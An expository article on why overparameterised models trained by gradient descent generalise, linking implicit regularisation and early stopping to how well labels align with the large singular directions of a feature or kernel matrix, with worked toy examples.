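# Label alignment and the implicit regularisation of gradient descent as an explanation of generalisation

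## The puzzle, and the feature matrix used to explain it

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a model's success on examples outside its training data. A supervised learning algorithm starts from a training set, a list of inputs with their correct answers, called labels. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions, until the predictions agree with the labels. The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that reduces the training error fastest. Practitioners then measure the error on a separate test set. The generalisation error is the test error minus the training error.

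Statisticians long advised against models with many parameters. A curve flexible enough to pass through every point of a noisy scatter plot usually does so by wiggling, and the wiggles don't help predict the next point. Classical learning theory makes this advice precise, as *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains for a philosophical audience. The theory assigns each class of models a capacity, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting any possible training sample. If a class has low capacity, the theory guarantees that training error and test error will probably be close. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows, and for today's large neural networks it no longer limits how far apart the two errors can be.

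Those networks are mostly overparameterised: they have more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit the training labels exactly. Yet many of them still predict new data well. One explanation starts from the fact that many settings of the weights fit the same training set, but gradient descent ends at a particular one. Researchers call such a preference implicit regularisation. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe it as training that behaves as if its objective contained an extra penalty, and they note that rigorous results mostly cover simple settings. This preference can explain good predictions only if the correct answers agree with it, so the explanation also needs label alignment, the tendency of real labels to follow the strongest patterns in the features.

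### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a benchmark with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random class. They then trained standard image classifiers on the relabelled data without changing the training settings. The table gives accuracies in per cent for training without the usual aids to generalisation; random guessing would give 10.

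| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

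The small Inception network, which has about 33 parameters for every training image, fitted 50,000 random labels as completely as the true ones, without retuning. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels, also without retuning. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with random pixels, and the networks still fitted the labels.

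Parameter counting cannot explain why the generalisation error was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Both runs used the same network and algorithm, so any number computed from the architecture alone is the same for both. More refined measures have similar problems. For example, Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a model class fits coin-flip labels on average, is close to its maximum for these networks, so the resulting bound on test error is trivial.

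Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment shows that gradient descent does not keep effective capacity low by reaching only a small part of what the architecture could express. If the reachable models formed a simple class, training error and test error would have to stay close, so training error on random labels would be high, but in the experiment it was not.

Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate devices such as a penalty on large weights, does not make the classical account work either. With all such devices off, the ImageNet network's test accuracy on true labels fell from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from chance.

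Two further results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relation between inputs and labels affects both how fast a network trains and how well it generalises. When they randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with that fraction. The networks had evidently learned the remaining signal while memorising the noise. Random labels also took longer to fit than true ones, by a small constant factor.

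The puzzle also arises without a neural network. Zhang and colleagues exactly fitted the training set of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with a kernel method, which is linear in a very large set of features chosen in advance. Without regularisation, its test error was 1.2%. So a linear model is a fair place to look for the mechanism.

### A feature matrix and its singular directions

A linear model predicts by multiplying each feature of an example by a weight and adding the results. Its training inputs form the feature matrix Φ, which has one row for each of n training examples and one column for each of d features. The table below adapts an example from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

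| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A linear model on this table is overparameterised, with seven weights for four examples. It can fit any four labels in infinitely many ways.

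The singular value decomposition writes the table as a sum of simple layers, Φ = UΣVᵀ = σ_1u_1v_1ᵀ + σ_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …. Each left singular vector u_i holds one number per example, and each right singular vector v_i holds one number per feature. These vectors all have length 1, and the u_i are at right angles to one another, as are the v_i. The singular values σ_i are never negative and are ordered, by convention, from largest to smallest.

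| Pattern across the examples (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Meaning | σ_i |
|---|---|---|
| u_1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | what all four share | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| u_2 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | animal against plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| u_3 = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | canary against salmon | 1 |
| u_4 = (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | oak against rose | 1 |

A left singular vector, called a "singular direction" here, is a pattern over examples. Its singular value measures how much of the table follows that pattern. The squared singular value σ_i² is the sum, over all features, of the squared dot product between the feature's column and u_i. For animal against plant, "moves" and "has roots" contribute 1 each and the four specific properties contribute ¼ each, so the total is 3. For canary against salmon, only "flies" and "swims" contribute, ½ each, so the total is 1. A large singular value therefore means that many features vary together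 in that pattern, or that a few features with large values do.

Which directions count as large depends on the choice and scaling of the features, and no feature matrix has a privileged scale. If somebody recorded "flies" as 10 instead of 1, the largest direction would become almost exactly the canary on its own.

The kernel matrix K = ΦΦᵀ contains the same information in a different form. It has one row and one column per example, and each entry measures the similarity of two examples by the dot product of their rows in Φ. In the toy table, each entry is the number of properties two items share, which is 3 for any item with itself, 2 for canary with salmon, and 1 for canary with oak. The eigenvectors of K (the patterns that K rescales without changing their shape) are the u_i, and its eigenvalues (the scaling factors) are the σ_i². For example, multiplying K by the animal-against-plant pattern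 returns the same pattern three times as large. Much of the literature works with K and refers to its top eigenvectors, while other papers refer to the same patterns as large singular directions.

### Where a neural network's features come from

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so it has no ready-made feature matrix. Researchers obtain one in two ways.

One way is to linearise the network around its starting weights θ_0. For a small change of the weights, the output on an input x is approximately

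f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0),

where the gradient ∇f(x; θ_0) lists how much the output on x responds to a nudge of each weight. This is a linear model whose features are those responses. Stacking the gradients of all training examples gives the Jacobian, with one row per example and one column per weight; for one output of the small Inception network on CIFAR10 it would have 50,000 rows and 1,649,402 columns. The Jacobian takes the place of Φ. Its kernel matrix is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. A large singular direction is now a pattern of outputs that many weights can push up or down together.

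Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, work out the smallest case, with two inputs of unit length and a fully connected network of infinite width. After rescaling, the kernel matrix has 1 on the diagonal and cos φ off it, where φ is the angle between the gradients at the two inputs. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, in which both outputs move together, with eigenvalue 1 + cos φ, and (1, −1)/√2, in which they move apart, with eigenvalue 1 − cos φ. When the two inputs are nearly alike, φ is small, so the eigenvalue for the pattern that distinguishes them is close to zero.

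Linearisation is useful only if the features stay nearly constant during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that they do in the limit of infinite width if the weights are scaled suitably. The kernel then converges to a fixed matrix at initialisation and stays constant from then on. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) compares networks of practical size with their linearised versions and finds close agreement across several architectures. Constant features depend on the scaling, however. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second infinite-width limit, with smaller output weights, in which the hidden layers do change during training. It calls this change feature learning and notes that linearised networks, which lack it, often appear to need far more data than real ones.

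The other way to build Φ is from the activations of a hidden layer. Each row lists the activations for one training example, one number per unit, and the last layer of the network is then a linear model on these features. Imani, Hu and White (2021) use this version in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*. In one example, they place points on a circle in two opposite clusters, so that the two singular values are 9.58 and 2.84. If the label separates one cluster from the other, the label vector y (the list of all training labels) lies mostly along the direction with the larger singular value. If the boundary between the labels instead runs through both clusters, y lies mostly along the direction with the smaller one. A linear model can separate the classes perfectly in both cases, so the two tasks don't differ in whether the model can express a solution.

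A hidden layer often has fewer units than the training set has examples, so a linear model on its features can produce only label vectors in the span of the singular vectors with non-zero singular values. A linear model on the Jacobian of an overparameterised network usually has no such restriction.

### The argument in three premises

With these definitions the explanation takes the following form.

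1. Gradient descent fits the large singular directions of Φ first and, if it runs until it fits every training label, ends at a solution with small weights.
2. Real labels lie mostly along the large singular directions.
3. What a model fits along the large directions carries over to new data.

Conclusion: trained overparameterised models generalise on real tasks and fail to generalise on random labels.

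If the animals in the toy table are labelled +1 and the plants −1, y lies wholly along the animal-against-plant direction. Of all the weight vectors that fit these labels exactly, the one with the smallest sum of squares puts ⅔ on "moves", −⅔ on "has roots", and ±⅓ on each of the four specific properties, for a sum of squares of 4/3. If canary and oak are instead labelled +1, and salmon and rose −1, y lies wholly along the two smallest directions. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squares then puts ±1 on each of the four specific properties, for a sum of 4. For a dog, which grows and moves but has none of the other properties, the first model outputs ⅔, which is correctly on the animal side, and the second outputs 0, which favours neither label.

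Premise 1, on what gradient descent does, can be proved mathematically for a linear model with a fixed Φ, trained on squared error from zero weights in small enough steps. The proof makes no assumption about how the labels were generated, so the premise holds for random labels as well as true ones. For an actual neural network, the premise also depends on training staying close to the linearised model, which has to be checked empirically.

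Small weights alone do not explain generalisation, and Zhang and colleagues themselves gave a counterexample. When they applied a wavelet transform, a standard image filter, to the MNIST images before fitting the labels exactly, the norm of the solution (the square root of the sum of squared weights) rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved from 1.2% to 0.6%. The norm is therefore a poor guide to which of two models predicts better when their feature matrices differ.

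Premise 2, on where real labels lie, is an empirical claim, so it has to be measured. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) reports that in ten real tasks, fewer than half of the directions with non-zero singular values held at least 90% of the part of y that the features could express. The premise fails for random labels. If each label is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, the expected squared component of y along every direction is 1, so the tenth of the n directions with the largest singular values holds about a tenth of the total. Marreddy and Liu explain the difference by assuming that similar inputs have similar labels. In their two-input example, this makes the component of y small along the direction with the small singular value. Their assumption is also a claim about data, so it explains premise 2 but does not prove it.

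Premise 3, on carrying over to new data, mixes the two kinds of claim. Mathematicians can prove bounds on the test error if new examples come from the same source as the training set and the labels follow the large directions. Both conditions are facts about the task. The algebra allows a sensible question to depend on a small direction. In the toy table, half of the squared length of the label "can it fly?" lies along the canary against salmon direction.

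Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection to explanations that appeal to low norm or smoothness. Classical theorems link the capacity of a model class to generalisation, but they know of no comparable theorem for the low norm of an individual model, and calling low norm "simplicity" makes an assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor. This is a good objection to an argument that relies on premise 1 alone. Premises 2 and 3 state the assumption explicitly in terms of a particular Φ, so it can be tested on a dataset and found false there.

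In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) showed that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the labels' components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix determine how fast gradient descent reduces the training error. They also used these components to bound the test error. On MNIST and CIFAR, the components of true labels were concentrated on the top eigenvectors, unlike those of random labels, which explains why Zhang and colleagues had seen networks fit random labels more slowly. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units and can be computed from the training inputs and labels before training a network.

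## What gradient descent fits first, and what it leaves out

For a linear model with squared error, premise 1 follows from a few lines of algebra that split training into one small problem per singular direction. Gradient descent works on all of them at once and progresses fastest where the singular value is large.

### One equation for each direction

Let w be the weight vector, so that Φw lists the model's outputs on the training examples. Half the squared error, ½‖Φw − y‖², has the gradient Φᵀ(Φw − y). Gradient descent therefore starts from w = 0 and repeats the step

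w ← w − ηΦᵀ(Φw − y).

Write a_i = v_iᵀw for the weight along the right singular vector v_i, and c_i = u_iᵀy for the part of the label vector along u_i. The model's output along u_i is σ_ia_i. Multiplying the step by v_iᵀ gives

a_i ← a_i + ησ_i(c_i − σ_ia_i).

No other direction appears in this equation. The weight comes to rest at c_i/σ_i, where the output along u_i equals c_i, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to that point by 1 − ησ_i². After t steps from zero,

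output along u_i = [1 − (1 − ησ_i²)^t] · c_i.

The bracket is the fraction of the label component that the model has fitted so far. The singular value enters it squared because changing the weight along v_i moves the outputs in proportion to σ_i, and the gradient along v_i is also proportional to σ_i. If η is below 1/σ_1², the fraction rises steadily from 0 to 1 in every direction with a non-zero singular value. If η is above 2/σ_1², the output along u_1 overshoots by more at each step and training diverges. This limit on η also restricts how fast the model can fit directions with small singular values. A direction whose singular value is a tenth of the largest needs at least about 50 steps to reach 63% of its label component.

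The toy table of canary, salmon, oak and rose has squared singular values 7, 3, 1 and 1. Suppose the label is "can it fly?", which is 1 for the canary and 0 for the others, and the step size η is 0.1.

| Steps | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

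By step 5 the model has mostly separated animals from plants, but it still gives the salmon a quarter of a flying animal's score. Separating the two animals takes about 15 more steps because that distinction lies along a direction with a small singular value.

### Why the limit has the smallest norm

If the model has enough features to fit any labels, training ends with weight c_i/σ_i along each v_i. Many other weight vectors fit the labels equally well. For "can it fly?", a weight of 1 on "flies" and 0 elsewhere fits exactly, and its squared weights sum to 1. Gradient descent ends with about 0.62 on "flies", −0.38 on "swims", 0.24 on "moves" and smaller weights on the rest, which gives a smaller sum of squares, 0.62.

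No exact fit has a smaller sum of squared weights than the one gradient descent reaches from zero. Every gradient step adds a linear combination of the rows of Φ to w, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of the rows. If some other w′ also fits the labels exactly, then Φ(w′ − w) = 0, so w′ − w is at right angles to every row and hence to w. By Pythagoras, ‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖w′ − w‖², so w′ is longer.

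The squared norm of the limit is

‖w‖² = Σ c_i²/σ_i² = yᵀK⁻¹y,

because K⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as K, with eigenvalues 1/σ_i². Each unit of squared label length costs 1/σ_i² in squared weight, so fitting a label along a small direction is expensive. Several bounds on test error are built on this quantity.

### The same labels in two positions

Suppose there are two directions, with singular values 10 and 1, and the step size η is 0.005. Each step multiplies the unfitted part of the labels by 0.5 along the first direction and by 0.995 along the second. If the label vector has squared length 100, we can compare two ways of splitting that total between the directions.

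| | 99 along the large direction, 1 along the small | 1 along the large direction, 99 along the small |
|---|---|---|
| Squared residual after 10 steps | 0.9 | 89.6 |
| Steps until it is below 1 | 6 | 459 |
| Squared norm of the weights after 10 steps | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Squared norm at convergence | 1.99 | 99.01 |

Small weights alone are not a sign of success. In the third row, the model with the badly aligned labels has the smaller weights after 10 steps because it has learned almost nothing.

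Imani and colleagues ran a larger version of this comparison on features computed from 1,000 CT scan images. They made one artificial label vector from the 10th singular direction alone (singular value about 70) and another by mixing the 5th direction (about 115) with a smaller amount of the 50th (about 30). The error on the mixed labels fell faster at first, then slowed once only the part along the 50th direction remained. The error on the single-direction labels fell at a constant rate and eventually became lower.

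When a representation is poorly aligned with the labels, gradient descent can fail to reach a good fit even if one exists. In another experiment, they took images from two classes of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs, and described each image by its similarity to every training image. An exact formula gave weights with zero training error on these features, but gradient descent still had a high training error when they ended the run, which they attribute to extremely slow convergence.

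### At convergence the model fits every direction

Gradient descent ignores the small singular directions, or projects the labels onto the large ones, only when training stops early, a condition that informal accounts often omit. As t grows, the fitted fraction tends to 1 for every non-zero singular value, so at interpolation the training outputs equal the labels, whichever singular directions the labels lie in. Otherwise the networks of Zhang and colleagues could not have fitted random labels.

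*Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* makes a subtler version of the mistake. It writes the squared error as a sum of terms (σ_ia_i − c_i)² and assumes that the labels have no component beyond the first k directions, so c_i = 0 in the later terms. Those terms become σ_i²a_i², which looks like a penalty on weights along small directions, and the paper concludes that least squares implicitly enforces label alignment. But the apparent penalty comes from the assumption. If c_i is not zero, the same term pulls the output along u_i towards c_i, so least squares enforces nothing about where labels lie. The mistake does not undermine the paper's method, which adds the penalty explicitly for unlabelled data from a second source, where there are no labels to counteract it.

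After full training, the preference for large directions is visible only in predictions on new inputs. If the 100 units of squared label length in the worked example come from 100 examples labelled +1 or −1, the examples typically differ from zero by 0.1 along v_2, where the singular value is 1, and by 1 along v_1. Both models fit all 100 labels, but the weight along v_2 is 1 in the first model and about 9.95 in the second. If a new example differs from a training example by 0.1 along v_2, the first model's output changes by 0.1 and the second's by almost 1, enough to move a correct prediction close to the boundary between the classes.

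The output changes by at most ‖w‖ times the change in features. Among the solutions that fit the labels, the minimum-norm solution therefore has the smallest bound on how fast its output can vary. Whether slow variation gives correct predictions depends on the task.

### Ridge regression and principal components

Statisticians have long used explicit methods that favour the directions with large singular values. Ridge regression minimises ‖Φw − y‖² + r‖w‖², where r sets the strength of the penalty. This splits into a separate quadratic problem for each direction, whose solution fits the fraction σ_i²/(σ_i² + r) of the label component. Principal-component regression runs ordinary least squares on only the directions with the largest singular values, so it fits the label component fully along those directions and not at all along the rest.

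With small steps, the fraction for gradient descent is close to 1 − exp(−ηtσ_i²). Setting r = 1/(ηt) puts all three methods on one scale. In the table, principal-component regression keeps the directions with σ_i² ≥ r.

| σ²/r | Gradient descent | Ridge | Principal-component regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% | 100% |
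| 100 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

In *Spectral Algorithms for Supervised Learning* (2007), Lo Gerfo, Rosasco and colleagues describe all three as filters on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. They add that such methods rely on the assumption that the first principal components carry most of the information, which is close to premise 2.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made the correspondence between stopped training and a penalty exact. They proved that the weights at any moment of training are the unique solution of a least-squares problem with a quadratic penalty. In the limit of small steps, and in the notation used here, the penalty coefficient on the squared weight along v_i is σ_i²/(exp(ηtσ_i²) − 1). When σ_i is small, this is about 1/(ηt), the same as the matching ridge penalty. When σ_i is large, it is almost zero,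 whereas ridge penalises every direction equally.

Ali and colleagues also compared the errors of the two methods, assuming that the labels are a linear function of the features plus noise of constant variance. When the penalty is matched to the stopping time, gradient descent's error in estimating the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for every stopping time and every feature matrix. The same bound holds for predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, they proved it only on average over true weight vectors, with no direction favoured. This average assumes that the labels have no special dependence on the large directions, and under that assumption a well-tuned ridge penalty is the best possible choice.

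Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, removed the averaging. They still assume a linear relation with noise, and features that are independent with thin tails after rescaling. On every such problem, gradient descent stopped at the right time has an error on new data at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge. On some of these problems, its error also shrinks faster than that of ridge as the training set grows, even with the best ridge penalty.

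Those problems are the ones with strongly aligned labels. In one family, the eigenvalues of the feature covariance (the population counterpart of σ_i²/n) fall as i^(−a), and a number r, unrelated to the ridge penalty, measures how strongly the true signal concentrates on the large ones. Gradient descent, stopped at the right time, achieves the best possible rate for every r, while ridge does so only up to r = 1. With a = 2 and r = 2, the error of gradient descent shrinks as n^(−8/9) and that of ridge no faster than n^(−4/5). Ridge is slower because, as the table above shows, a penalty strong enough to suppress noise along the small directions also removes some of the signal along the large ones, where an aligned label has most of its length. Gradient descent removes far less of that signal.

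### Early stopping

Early stopping was used to solve integral equations before it was used in machine learning. In 1951 Louis Landweber published a method for solving these equations, now recognisable as gradient descent on squared error. Such equations arise when recovering a signal from indirect, noisy measurements. Dividing by a small singular value magnifies the noise, so the iteration first approaches a good solution and later drifts away from it. Ali and colleagues trace the deliberate use of early stopping in these problems to Strand in 1974, and its use in neural networks to Morgan and Bourlard in 1989.

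Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, later derived a stopping rule for learning from random samples by trading off two errors, bias and variance. They compare two runs of gradient descent on a kernel model, both starting from zero. One uses the training sample, and the other, which is hypothetical, uses the whole population. Bias is the distance between the population run and the true relation between inputs and labels, and it shrinks with time. Variance is the gap between the two runs, which is small at first and grows as the sample run fits chance features of the sample. The best time to stop is therefore an intermediate one.

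For a constant learning rate, Yao and colleagues stop after about m^(1/(2r+2)) steps, where m is the number of training examples and r again measures how strongly the true relation concentrates on the large eigenvalues. With 10,000 examples, that is 10 steps for r = 1 and about 22 for r = ½, so a better-aligned task needs less training. They prove that the error then falls at least as fast as m^(−r/(2r+2)) as m grows, but note that this rate is not the best possible. The rule also requires r, which is not known in advance for a real task, so in practice people decide when to stop by watching the error on held-out examples.

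The same paper contrasts early stopping with ridge, whose guarantees stop improving once the signal concentrates strongly enough on large directions. The inverse-problem literature calls this saturation. In the analysis of Lo Gerfo and colleagues, ridge's error rate never gets better than n^(−1/3). Early stopping does not saturate, and its rate approaches m^(−1/2) as r grows.

The same preference appears during the training of real networks, for which the linear theory is at best an approximation. In *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2020) searched Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes and used the search terms as unchecked labels. Between 10% and 50% of these labels were correct, depending on the class. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the resulting 1.45 million images and stopped after about 60 passes through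 the data. The network had an error of 10.56% on the ImageNet test images, compared with 15% when trained on the original 130,000 hand-checked images.

In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, about half of the 426,500 training labels were wrong. After about 30 passes through the data, a smaller ResNet predicted the given label for almost all of a correctly labelled subset, but for only about 65% of the full training set. If it had fitted all the correct labels, it had also fitted about 30% of the wrong ones.

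These results show that gradient descent fits correct labels well before incorrect ones. Yilmaz and Heckel did not measure singular directions, so the results do not establish that these are the reason. Much of the improvement over hand-checked data also comes from having more data, since the noisy datasets were around ten times larger and contained more correct labels in total.

### Starting from weights other than zero

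If training starts at some w_0, the equation for each direction still holds, and each step multiplies the distance from c_i/σ_i by 1 − ησ_i². The effect of w_0 eventually disappears along directions with a non-zero singular value, but gradient descent never changes the part of w_0 orthogonal to the rows of Φ. It therefore converges to the exact fit closest to w_0, which is the minimum-norm solution only if w_0 is a linear combination of the rows, such as zero.

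The leftover part has no effect on the training outputs, but it can make predictions on new inputs much worse. In the toy table, suppose "moves" and "has roots" start with weights of 5 and "grows" starts with −5. All four items grow, and each either moves or has roots, so these starting weights cancel on every training example and gradient descent doesn't remove them. A mushroom grows but neither moves nor has roots. If the labels are +1 for animals and −1 for plants, the minimum-norm model gives the mushroom 0, while the model with this start gives it −5, compared with −1 for the plants in the table.

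A linearised neural network has a similar problem. Its weight changes start at zero, so gradient descent finds the smallest change that fits the data, but the network already produces some outputs before training. Gradient descent therefore fits the difference between the labels and these initial outputs, and the fractions derived above apply to the components of that difference. Part of the untrained network's output remains in its predictions on new inputs. Experiments are needed to determine how much the scale of the starting weights matters in practice.

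### Logistic loss

Classifiers are usually trained with a logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output multiplied by the label of +1 or −1. The loss falls towards zero as m grows, but never reaches it. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly, as one nearly always does in an overparameterised linear model, scaling it up always lowers the loss. No finite weights therefore minimise the loss, and the weights grow without limit during training.

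The first step from zero is the same as for squared error, apart from a factor of ½, so training again favours large directions at the start. After that, the equations for the directions are no longer independent, because an example contributes less to the gradient as its m grows.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. They proved that

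w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example an m of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the largest gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The reason is that the loss falls off exponentially. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest m dominate the gradient, until in effect only the examples nearest the boundary move the weights. Since the growing term eventually outweighs any starting point, the result holds for every w_0, in contrast to squared error. It is specific to gradient descent, and other optimisers such as Adam can end in different directions.

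Labels that lie along the directions where K has large eigenvalues guarantee a wide margin. Minimum-norm interpolation of ±1 labels requires m = 1 for every example, while the maximum-margin problem requires only m ≥ 1. Its solution ŵ therefore satisfies ‖ŵ‖² ≤ yᵀK⁻¹y, so the margin, 1/‖ŵ‖, is at least 1/√(yᵀK⁻¹y). Misaligned labels can also have a wide margin, because the classifier doesn't have to match their numerical values.

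Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to that direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why continued training can improve test accuracy long after the training error reaches zero.

Label noise can reverse that advice. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study data in which the true probability of each label is a logistic function of the features, so some examples get the less likely label. If gradient descent is stopped at a suitable time, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. If it runs forever, its predicted probabilities tend to 0 or 1, even where its predictions are wrong, and its expected logistic loss on new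 data is unbounded. For a broad class of these problems, gradient descent with early stopping also needs only polynomially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while any method that fits every training label needs exponentially many.

Their simulation used 2,000 features and 1,000 examples and placed the true signal entirely in the 100 largest directions. Test loss and test error were both low at intermediate stopping times but rose once the model fitted all the labels. So good alignment did not prevent full training from hurting test performance. The stopping times in their theorems depend on the true weights, so the results describe only what an ideally timed stop can achieve.

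### Several linear layers

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity computes W₂W₁x, which a single matrix could also compute. It trains differently from a single matrix, though, because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights of the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for whitened inputs, which are rescaled to have the same variance in every direction.

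With whitened inputs a single-layer model has no preferred directions, and it fits the same fraction of everything at the same time. The two-layer network does have an order, but it comes from a different matrix. This is the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each output varies with each input. Call one of its singular values s, and let u be the strength with which the network currently reproduces the corresponding pattern. If both layers start with small, balanced weights, then

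τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor u on the right makes growth very slow while the weights are small. The curve stays flat for a long time, rises sharply and then levels off at s. The time to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s.

If two patterns have s = 10 and s = 1 and both start at u = 0.001, a two-layer network has learned 0.25% of the weak pattern when it has learned half of the strong one. A single-layer model on the same inputs would have learned half of the weak pattern by the time it had learned half of the strong one. The two-layer network therefore comes much closer to learning its patterns one after another.

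A hidden layer with fewer units than there are patterns limits what the network can express, so the network learns only the strongest patterns, however long it trains. This is the only case here in which gradient descent leaves patterns out permanently, as principal-component regression does.

The important change for premise 1 is that the labels help determine what a multi-layer network fits first. Such a network can favour a pattern because the outputs depend on it strongly, whereas a single-layer model fits the large directions of Φ first, whatever the labels are. The ordering in the multi-layer case also needs several outputs, because with one label per example the correlation matrix has only one singular value.

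Saxe and colleagues tested the formula in simulations on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a network with a nonlinear activation function. They warn that the nonlinear network's agreement with the formula probably depends on the task.

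## Whether real labels lie along the large directions

Gradient descent fits label components with large singular values faster than those with small ones. How much of the label vector lies along each singular direction depends on the dataset and its features. Researchers measure this in several ways, which can give different results for the same labels.

### Four measures of alignment

Imani and colleagues add up the squared label components along every direction whose singular value is at least some threshold τ:

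E(τ) = sum of (u_iᵀy)² over all i with σ_i ≥ τ.

At τ = 0 the sum equals the squared length of y. As τ rises, the sum stays high for well-aligned labels and drops early for badly aligned ones. Doubling every feature would double every singular value and make any labels look better aligned, so the features are first rescaled so that no row is longer than 1.

*Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* instead counts directions. It defines k(ε) as the smallest k for which the directions after the kth hold less than a fraction ε of the norm of the label vector y. The count covers only the part of y that the features can express. Because ε is a fraction of the norm, the directions left out by k(0.1) hold less than 1% of the squared norm.

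Kernel-target alignment is older. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), compare the kernel matrix K with yyᵀ, whose entries are +1 for two examples with the same label and −1 for two with different labels. They regard yyᵀ as the ideal kernel for the task. If we treat each matrix as one long list of numbers, the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

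A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²) = Σ λ_i c_i² / (√(Σ λ_i²) · ‖y‖²).

Here λ_i = σ_i², c_i = u_iᵀy, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K.

The fourth measure is yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ c_i²/λ_i, the squared norm of the exact fit that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. Smaller values mean better alignment.

The table shows all four applied to label vectors of squared length 100. The first two rows are the worked example from the previous section, with singular values 10 and 1.

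| Kernel eigenvalues | Squared label length along them | Share of E(τ) at τ = 5 | k(0.2) | A | yᵀK⁻¹y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | 99 and 1 | 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 100 and 1 | 1 and 99 | 1% | 2 | 0.02 | 99.01 |
| 100 and 0.0001 | 99 and 1 | 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 10,000.99 |
| Ten of 100, the rest 0 | 100, all within the ten | 100% | 1 to 10 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

For the first row, A is (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1)/√(100² + 1²) = 0.99. For the second, it is (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1)/√(100² + 1²) = 0.02. All four measures agree on these two rows.

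In the third row, kernel-target alignment is still 0.99 because the tiny eigenvalue hardly affects it, but an exact fit needs a squared weight norm of about 10,000 to reproduce the last 1% of the labels. The norm matters if training continues to interpolation, while alignment is the more relevant number if training stops early, because gradient descent will have barely fitted the small direction.

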